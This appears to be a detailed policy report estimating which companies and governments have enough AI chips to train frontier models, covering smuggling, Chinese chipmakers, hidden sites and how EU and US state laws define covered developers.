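| 5 × 10^26 | 60 | 35% | 25% | 1.10 million | OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic |
| 5 × 10^26 | 60 | 25% | 25% | 1.54 million | OpenAI, DeepMind |
| 5 × 10^26 | 90 | 35% | 10% | 1.84 million | None |
| 2.5 × 10^27 | 90 | 35% | 100% | 919,000 | All except SpaceXAI |

If a training run is limited to 10 per cent of an organisation's chip fleet, the test implies that nobody could have matched a model that already existed. Final training runs accounted for close to 10 per cent of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, but that was an average over the year. A three-month run can occupy a much larger share of the fleet while it is under way.

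A regulator should compare the minimum cluster with an organisation's whole fleet to decide whether it could train a frontier system. The quarter-of-fleet test is still useful for judging whether it could do so without seriously disrupting its other business. Uncertainty about fleet sizes matters less than the choice of test. In the 735,000 row, only Meta's 90 per cent interval in the database spans the line, although SpaceXAI's does too if the wider interval in the documentation is right. By mid-2026 SpaceXAI had 1.1 million H100e and passed even this test. It would fail again if Anthropic were now using more than about 410,000 H100e at Colossus 2.

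### How many runs the world's chips could support

About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to install. At 184,000 H100e per run, they could have supported at most 87 Grok 4-sized runs at once. If installation takes six months, about 12 million were running and the maximum falls to 65.

The real number was far lower, partly because the ceiling was calculated without regard to who controls the chips. The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38 per cent of the 16 million. Those chips could support 33 runs if the developers used them for nothing else. If each developer used at most a quarter of its fleet for such runs, OpenAI and DeepMind could do two each, Anthropic and Meta one each, and SpaceXAI none, for a total of six.

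The other 62 per cent of the chips are spread across many owners and sites, often without the fast links that a single run needs. They are also used for other work, which Epoch AI suggests includes running smaller developers' models, open-weight models, recommender systems, and models for images, biology and robotics. Utilisation could lower the number further. Epoch AI says that 1 million H100e could support "dozens" of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, while the assumptions in the worked example give 130.

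The developers' share of the world's computing power also affects who else could join them. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's running chips, and that all five developers probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, and the world's about threefold. If those rates continued, a 20 per cent share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent in five. Epoch AI offers this only as an illustration, but such growth would leave fewer chips for anyone else to rent.

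### Who could reassign or rent enough

Microsoft and Amazon each own far more than a minimum cluster and develop large models of their own. Epoch AI thinks these efforts are less mature than Google's or Meta's and does not know how much compute they use. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta alone holds 769,000 H100e. Amazon had installed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. If Anthropic used 58 per cent of them, as Epoch AI's assumptions imply, about 390,000 H100e remained for Amazon and its other customers.

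To train a model as large as Grok 4, either company might have to take chips away from paying customers. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors of this possibility, saying that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs". Oracle and CoreWeave could in principle do the same, but they have no comparable AI laboratory, so they belong on a list of suppliers.

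The evidence on Chinese companies is much thinner. They have about 5 per cent of the world's computing power, or about 1 million H100e excluding smuggled chips, which is enough for at most five clusters of 184,000. Huawei's site at Horinger has 81,000 H100e. If its chips worked as efficiently as H100s, it could match Grok 4's training compute in about 200 days, within the nine months that Epoch AI considers economic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does not yet cover Chinese developers. The researchers explain that they know the US industry better, but they count the leading Chinese laboratories as globally competitive despite their having less compute.

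A start-up has to rent its chips. Renting 184,000 H100e for 90 days costs about $800 million at $2 an hour per H100e, and about $1.8 billion at the $4.50 that Google pays SpaceX. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts hundreds of AI start-ups that have raised at least $100 million. At $2 an hour, $100 million rents only about 23,000 H100e for 90 days, too few even for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Suppliers also prefer long commitments, and SemiAnalysis calls five-year contracts typical. Renting 184,000 H100e for five years at $2 an hour would cost about $16 billion.

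Reflection AI shows that a start-up can nonetheless get a minimum cluster. If the estimate that it has 46,000 H100e is right, Reflection AI could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 72 days. It owns none of those chips, so it would not appear in a list of chip owners. The estimate assumes that Reflection AI pays the same price as Google. At twice that price, it would have only 23,000 H100e.

Government projects are mostly smaller or still only planned. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) find that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. They know of no major AI cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. The US government's El Capitan supercomputer had 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus in March 2025, equivalent to about 44,000 H100s.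 That is just above the minimum for a 10^26 training run, though the national laboratory that operates it would have to set aside its other work.

The list uses the same two thresholds as before. For organisations below 184,000, the last column gives the time they would need at 35 per cent utilisation.

| Organisation | Evidence of capacity (H100e) | 10^26 FLOP in 90 days (37,000) | Match Grok 4 in 90 days (184,000) |
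|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | 615,000 to 1.74 million each, December 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 769,000 at one site | Yes | Yes, by reassigning chips |
| Amazon | About 390,000 of Trainium2 beyond Anthropic's estimated share | Yes | Yes, by reassigning chips |
| Tesla | 120,000, September 2025 | Yes | No, about 4½ months |
| Huawei | 81,000 at Horinger | Yes, if its chips match the H100's efficiency | No, about 7 months |
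| Reflection AI | About 46,000, inferred from rent | Yes | No, about a year |
| US government | About 44,000 at El Capitan | Narrowly | No, about a year |

The gap between the columns is wide enough that modest errors would not change the result for the organisations in the first three rows. Reflection AI and the US government are within 25 per cent of the lower line, so a small change in utilisation or run length could take them off the list.

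### Who could have enough within a year

Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An organisation whose fleet grew at that pace would need 74,000 H100e today to reach 184,000 in a year. Tesla and Huawei have more than that. Reflection AI has less, but a company that rents chips can grow much faster than average, as Anthropic did when it gained over 220,000 chips in about a month.

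Contracts are better evidence than growth rates of who will have a new cluster next year. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, so most of the organisations that will have one have probably signed for it already. A company can sign a lease before it has the chips, and Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by June. Meta signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks little of that capacity was running by the end of the year. A regulator that asked only about current use would have missed the capacity that was not yet running.

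Building a new site usually takes too long for a newcomer to qualify within a year. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that the time it takes to get a data centre running affects its profitability more than electricity prices or tax breaks do. They rank the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the fastest places to complete large projects and Germany as the slowest. They expect the gigawatt-scale sites planned in France and Australia to match, at best, what industry leaders built years earlier. A government that wants a frontier model within a year would therefore have to rent or take over an existing site.

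### Staff, data and money

An organisation needs more than chips to train a frontier model. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that only about $8 billion of this paid for compute, which leaves more than half for staff, data and other costs.

Meta had about 1 million H100e for its laboratory at the end of 2025 and still spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. The newsletter Second Thoughts wrote in May 2026 that only five companies had been able to spend at the frontier level and that three of them were having little success. It attributed Meta's problems to dysfunction and changes of leadership. This is one newsletter's opinion, and the order of the leading developers changes within months. But it is consistent with SpaceX's decision to rent out a whole site to a competitor,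 which suggests that SpaceXAI could not earn as much from those chips itself.

Anthropic, by contrast, held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026 and had about 5,300 staff in September, according to thezvi. Yet it told investors that it had consistently had too little compute to meet demand. Even with that money, it could get more chips quickly only if another company was willing to give up a finished cluster.

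Beside each chip estimate, a regulator could also record the models an organisation has released, the size of its research staff, its access to training data, and the money it could spend. Tesla has enough chips for a 10^26 run but uses them for its work on cars and robots, so officials could ask whether it has a team working on general-purpose models before treating it like OpenAI. Removing Tesla from the list permanently would be a mistake, because an organisation that has the chips but lacks the staff could become a frontier developer sooner than one that has the staff but lacks the chips. Meta rebuilt its research team within months in 2025, while companies usually have to order chips more than a year ahead.

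## Organisations the count misses

The seven organisations on the list that could match Grok 4's training run within 90 days are all American companies whose chips, sites or bills are at least partly public. The list is much less reliable for organisations that buy through intermediaries, rent abroad, use Chinese chips or hide what they own.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, gives a rough limit on what the list could be missing. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e to a named company and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could probably trace much of the 4.5 million not yet tied to a named company, leaving about a million H100e unaccounted for. That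 is 5.4 times the 184,000 needed to match Grok 4.

### Smuggled chips

US export rules have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into mainland China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate equals 3.6 clusters of 184,000 H100e, and the interval runs from 1.6 to 8.7 clusters.

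Epoch AI reached the figure by two routes. The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100e left legitimate supply chains or went missing. Servers from the US manufacturer Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and chips imported by Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (111,000), make up about 90 per cent of that total. Epoch AI lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling.

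Most of the uncertainty comes from the allowance for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators have found about a quarter of all diverted chips, partly by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Its text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, though a footnote gives 10 to 60. If 150,000 of the alleged H100e really reached China and were a quarter of the total, smugglers moved 600,000. The total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and under 190,000 at 80 per cent. The full model gives a median of 530,000.

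The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It thinks these sellers handle about 82 per cent of the chips, so it raised the result to include buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate for the two years is 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

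Epoch AI then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only if the two estimates are wrong for different reasons. Both rely on some of the same press reports, so the true range could be wider. Taken separately, the estimates span 180,000 to 2.3 million, or 1 to 12.5 clusters.

Three other estimates are similar but not independent, because they share a method and would also share its mistakes. In CNAS (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The report describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist called the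 data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from them and estimated 169,000 chips for 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from their 2024 figure and reached 452,000 H100e for the two years.

Courts have tested little of this, as the largest case shows. The US Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 press release, describes charges against a co-founder of a US server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. Fortune (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro, which prosecutors have not accused of wrongdoing. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them went on to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. If $2.5 billion of servers is 141,000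 H100e, $510 million is about 29,000, too few for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted. In a much smaller case, a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s.

A training run needs its chips under one owner's control and on a fast network, so smuggled chips equal to 3.6 clusters do not mean that three or four more organisations could match Grok 4. In the press reports that Epoch AI collected, one dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. A broker's order of about 2,400 chips for an electrical appliance company was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. At 300 chips an order, a buyer would need more than 600 orders to get 184,000 chips.

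Official records also show small purchases. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments worth a total of $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

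However, small orders don't rule out a large buyer. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for most of the alleged volume, and the Justice Department does not name the final customers in China. A large Chinese technology company could have added tens of thousands of smuggled chips to those it bought legally. Epoch AI lists smuggling customers separately from official Chinese customers but does not know how far they overlap. Smuggling is therefore more likely to have enlarged the chip stock of a company that a regulator already knows about than to have created a new candidate.

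The world total already includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia recorded them as sales. Epoch AI assumes that most passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies, so they are part of the 3 million or more H100e with no clear owner.

Mismatched records are the best sign of diversion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The indictment may cover some of the same servers, so a regulator should use the trade gap to check the smuggling estimate, not add it to the estimate. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's record of the company's sites listed only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China or been in storage or in transit.

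### Chinese companies renting abroad

A Chinese developer can use Nvidia's best chips without importing any. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Malaysia's government was looking into a *Wall Street Journal* account of Chinese engineers who had flown to Malaysia with data to train models in data centres there. Oracle rents chips to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to Epoch AI.

According to Epoch AI, US export controls as of April 2026 generally allowed customers to rent chips through the cloud, provided they were not on a sanctions list and did not put the chips to a prohibited use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that regulators had proposed rules to stop restricted customers from getting equivalent computing power this way. A list based on smuggling cases would miss these cloud tenants because they have broken no export rule.

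The scale of offshore renting is poorly known. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the compute available to China, including offshore cloud services, at about 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's figures for chips inside China, including smuggled ones, come to about 1.8 million. The difference is about 1 million H100e, enough for five clusters of 184,000, but it is only a rough guide to offshore renting because the two estimates use different methods and may refer to different dates.

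Megaspeed also matters as a supplier. If the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found had the same mix of models as the missing ones, they would come to about 190,000 H100e, just over the number needed to match Grok 4. The chips are spread over several sites, and there is no evidence on record that one customer uses them all. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

Satellite images and customs records don't show who is renting a chip, but a cloud company's billing records do, so some proposals would make these companies check their customers.

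### Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would equal 880,000 H100e, or 4.8 clusters of 184,000. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's expected output of 23 million H100e, and no more than 6 per cent even at the extremes of the estimate.

About 750,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training. Huawei designed them for processing users' prompts, and they probably use slower memory than most AI chips. Each has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, so together they equal roughly 375,000 H100e. The other chips come to about 505,000 H100e, or 2.7 clusters. Epoch AI also thinks Huawei's chips reach a smaller share of their peak speed than Nvidia's because Huawei's software is less mature. If they sustained 17.5 per cent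 of peak instead of 35, matching Grok 4 in 90 days would take 368,000 H100e.

Huawei's output may not keep growing at this rate. Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 of this year's chips depend on fast foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and expects that stock to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

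Revenue gives a partial check on the estimate of 1.5 million chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects sales to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Spread over 1.5 million chips, $12 billion is $8,000 each, far below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the better version of Huawei's newest chip. Either Huawei's other chip models are very cheap, or it keeps many chips for its own data centres, or it will make fewer than expected. A regulator looking for Chinese fleets near the minimum would start with the named customers.

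Epoch AI's count of Chinese chips covers only Huawei's, but other Chinese companies also sell AI chips. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese suppliers will sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026. Subtracting Huawei's $12 billion leaves $9 billion for the other suppliers. If they charged as much per H100e as Huawei, that would buy about 660,000 H100e. This combines two unrelated revenue forecasts, so it shows only that the count could be missing several clusters' worth of chips.

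Customs and production records suggest that the estimates for China are plausible. Epoch AI used them to estimate that about 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there. Chinese companies' legally acquired chips were just over 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, and the median smuggling estimate adds about 3 percentage points, for a total of about 8 per cent.

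### Secret sites

Governments and companies may also have unannounced clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) warned that Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters should be read as lower-bound estimates.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, cooling equipment makes a large site hard to hide. A cluster of 10,000 H100e fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but produces about 10 MW of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large chillers, which buildings of that size rarely have. Among US commercial buildings, 43 per cent of those above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100e the cooling units look like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and at 100 the whole cluster fits in a shipping container.

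Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can mostly find sites of 10,000 H100e or more if nobody is trying to hide them. They rely on one test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. In the test sample, it identified every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Epoch AI has difficulty finding sites below about 100 MW, which is compatible with this result because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than knowing which part of a country to photograph.

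Electricity records are less specific, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw power at a steady rate, as data centres do. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some using up to 500 MW. Ansari considers power monitoring and infrared imaging good enough for coarse detection today, but neither can tell AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. He found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

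The estimates are much less certain if the owner is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that little research exists on concealment and that intelligence agencies may be able to find more than public researchers.

A secret cluster of 37,000 H100e, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days, is possible. A secret cluster of 184,000 H100e, enough to match Grok 4's training compute in the same time, is much less likely. It would need about 390 MW of IT power with Huawei's chips, at the ratio of power to compute that Epoch AI found at Horinger, or 150 to 270 MW with Nvidia's. But a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e could match Grok 4's training compute in about five and a half months, so a regulator worried about secret projects should not rely on a threshold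 that assumes a 90-day run.

A big site leaves many traces when nobody conceals it, as Horinger shows. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025, so satellites could have seen construction for 20 months. Besides the signs it used at Abilene, Epoch AI looked for spinning cooling fans and water vapour, and for one building it used a local government notice that construction was complete. It expects Horinger to grow from 81,000 H100e in August 2026 to 104,000 by the end of the year. Even here the number of chips is partly assumed, because Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent.

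A secret site would also need a supply of chips, and a cluster of 184,000 H100e would take about a fifth of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

### Training over many small sites

A developer could also avoid having a large site by using decentralised training, in which many small sites work together over ordinary internet connections. Each site could be too small to notice from above, and the chips could have different owners. Google has already trained one model across several data centres, but these were big and joined by its own network.

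A developer would need 184 sites of 1,000 H100e each to match Grok 4 in 90 days, if the chips worked as efficiently as in a normal cluster. They would probably be less efficient because of the slow connections between sites. At half the normal efficiency the developer would need 368 sites, and at a quarter it would need 736, with 736,000 H100e in total. That is more than the median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China in two years. Spreading out the training makes each site harder to detect, but the developer has to buy more chips to make up for the lost efficiency, which makes the purchases easier to spot.

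Regulators can use the same measure to judge announcements of decentralised training. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about one eight-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. For each such run, a regulator should record the FLOP, the number of sites and the share of peak speed that the chips sustained, to track whether the method is getting closer to frontier scale.

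Koopmanschap and Barten expect compute thresholds to become harder to enforce as developers train models over slow connections and as faster chips fit the same computing power into smaller buildings. They do not estimate how quickly either change will happen, and their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards. Ansari points out that programs using power and network data to recognise AI training have reached 95 per cent accuracy in clouds where the provider cooperates, but become less accurate when a run is split between providers.

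### Stating a count with its errors

A regulator can publish a firm minimum by counting only organisations that would still qualify if their true capacity were half the estimate. All seven organisations at the 184,000 line pass that test. At the 37,000 line, Tesla and Huawei also pass, which makes nine, but Reflection AI and the US government do not. The published minimum should give the date of the evidence, which for most of the seven is December 2025.

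The likely range for organisations that could match Grok 4 in 90 days is 7 to 12, which allows for Chinese developers that nobody can yet name with confidence. The five leading US developers used about 38 per cent of the world's running chips. If leading Chinese developers used the same share of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates, they would have about 1.1 million, enough for five clusters of 184,000. The top of the range assumes these chips are split evenly, but one or two companies probably have most of them. At ChinaTalk's upper estimate of 4.8 million, the top of the range would be 16.

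No similar range is possible at the 37,000 line, because the 3 million or more Nvidia H100e with no clear owner could in theory supply dozens of organisations. Publishing "at least nine" with no upper figure is more honest.

The unknowns belong next to the count, with their sizes.

| Unknown | Possible size (H100e) | Clusters of 184,000 | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 1.6 to 8.7 | Court cases, mismatched trade records, chips missing from sites |
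| Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Roughly 1 million | About 5 | Cloud companies' billing records |
| Chinese chips made in 2026 | 880,000 from Huawei, perhaps 660,000 from others | 4.8, perhaps 3.6 more | Suppliers' revenue, memory supply, new sites |
| A single hidden site | Up to about 100,000 | 0.5 | Cooling equipment, construction, power use, chip purchases |
| Training over many small sites | No reliable estimate | Unknown | Chip purchases, published training runs |

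Adding the rows together would count some chips twice. A chip that a Chinese company rents from Oracle is already in Oracle's total, and a hidden site in China would probably hold smuggled or Huawei chips already counted in other rows.

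## Legal tests that decide who is covered

A regulator with a list of candidate actors still needs a rule for deciding which of them the law covers. The frontier AI laws in force cover developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train, and three US states give heavier duties to developers with high revenue. None of these laws uses an organisation's chip count as a test. The name for the covered models also varies. The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* contrasts the "dual-use foundation models" of President Biden's executive order with the "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" of the EU AI Act.

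### Training compute in the EU

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) must then assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents. The FLOP figure is a proxy for a comparison between models. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and Article 51(3) lets the European Commission change the figure as chips and algorithms improve.

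In the worked example, 10^25 FLOP takes 3,700 H100e, which would cost about $16 million to rent. That cluster is a tenth the size of the lower threshold for the candidate-actor list, so a regulator enforcing the EU Act needs a longer list.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers decide the size of a training run before they start it, so most should notify the Commission before training begins or soon after. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would reach the threshold on its ninth day.

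In its notification, the provider of a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to substantiate the argument, and if the Commission rejects it, the model stays in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria listed in an annex to the Act. These include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of business users. The provider can ask for a review of the designation after six months if it has new reasons.

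Before the duties began in August 2025, Kumar and Manning thought it unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose models. They expected the Act to exclude models that developers train and release only outside the EU, for example in China, and to cover some companies that modify another developer's model.

Regulators depend on developers to report their own training compute. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical way to verify the figures. A chip count offers a rough check. If a developer kept 100,000 H100e busy on one run for 90 days and reported 8 × 10^25 FLOP, that figure would imply that its chips sustained only about 10 per cent of their peak speed, and an official could ask the developer to explain the low rate.

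### The 10^26 line in the United States

US rules use the 10^26 FLOP threshold from Biden's order, which is ten times the EU AI Act's. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, used the same figure to define "controlled models", but the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill with a 10^26 threshold, and a year later signed SB 53, which has the same threshold. New York and Illinois followed. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois figure mirrors the one in Biden's order.

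SB 1047's final version added a second condition, that the training compute cost at least $100 million. The 10^26 FLOP run in the worked example costs about $160 million, so it would have met this condition, but it would have become exempt once chip rents fell below about $1.25 an hour.

The US compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so a second-tier developer can be covered in the EU but not in the US. Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train Mistral Large 2, about twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the US one. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) judged from published estimates that neither Mistral nor the Canadian developer Cohere had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP by 30 July 2026. They also found that none of the jurisdictions they studied outside the EU legally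 requires model developers to evaluate their models.

The state laws partly settle whether post-training counts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a Senate text of 19 May, adds the compute used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Some important models probably still fall below the US threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If OpenAI built its first reasoning model, o1, on GPT-4o and used another 30 per cent on post-training, the total was about 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, or about half the US threshold and five times the EU one.

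Modified open-weight models are harder to classify. Under the Illinois text, a company that modifies someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer only if it meets the definition for the modified version. If the computation used by the original developer counts towards that version, a firm with only a few chips could qualify by fine-tuning a very large model. New York's wording makes this less likely because the definition, quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, is based on the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". Because it includes intended use, it can also cover a developer that has started a training run but not finished it.

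### Cluster size

According to Ansari, the cluster test in Biden's order set a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s and applied to providers whose clusters also had networking of more than 100 gigabits per second. Such a test has the advantage of applying as soon as the cluster exists, even before anyone trains a model on it.

The threshold is about 101,000 H100s, so a site with exactly 100,000 would have been just under it. Counting 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones would lower the threshold to around 50,000.

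Few clusters were large enough for the test to cover while the order was in force. By Epoch AI's dates, xAI's Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100e in September 2024, eleven months after Biden signed the order. It doubled in size in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. By November 2026 the five largest sites each had 8 to 15 times the 100,000 H100e. A fixed threshold for clusters therefore goes out of date, as one for training runs does.

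The cluster test would also have identified Oracle and Amazon as chip owners, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have appeared only as their customers. The order dealt with some customers through separate duties on cloud companies.

### Revenue

California, New York and Illinois all start from the 10^26 FLOP test and then use revenue to pick out "large frontier developers".

| Law | Signed | In force | Large frontier developer |
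|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks due from 1 January 2028 | Revenue above $500 million |

The dates come from DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and two accounts of the Illinois law, McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In all three states, revenue means the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year.

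Under the May text of the Illinois bill, every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Only large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and hire an independent auditor every year. A company is therefore covered if it meets the compute test, and has these extra duties if it also meets the revenue test.

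An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same owner. SpaceXAI's total therefore includes SpaceX's revenue. The definition of a "person" in the New York and Illinois laws covers companies and other non-governmental organisations, so a US government laboratory could train a model of any size without becoming a frontier developer. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which in principle includes Chinese companies.

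Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that spent more than $5 million on the compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue figure. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a developer now risks up to $1 million for its first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

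The change matters most for well-funded start-ups. Reflection AI pays SpaceX $150 million a month for chips, so it would pass $100 million of compute spending within a month, provided most of that compute went into frontier models. If it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP but earned less than $500 million a year, it would have only the lighter duties.

Officials can usually establish a company's revenue more easily than its training compute, because companies already keep accounts for investors and tax authorities. But the previous year's revenue is a poor guide to what a company is training now. A developer backed by investors could build a very capable model before selling anything.

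### The case for regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the fullest case for an entity test, which is based on the company instead of a single model. They suggest that a law could apply once a company's annual spending on AI research or on compute passes a set amount. US law often regulates the company where risky products change quickly, as in finance and insurance. By their count, only five to ten US firms build frontier systems.

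Their main objection to compute thresholds is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1 performs better the longer it works on a question, and that work uses computing power after training has ended. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though they think its training compute almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

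They also expect training compute to become harder to measure. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a law has to specify whether the repeated work counts. If models keep learning after release, it has to specify whether all the compute used to run them counts. A developer might use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then train a powerful successor below the threshold. Legislators could settle each of these points, but states might settle them differently, and companies would have a reason to arrange their accounting to stay under the threshold.

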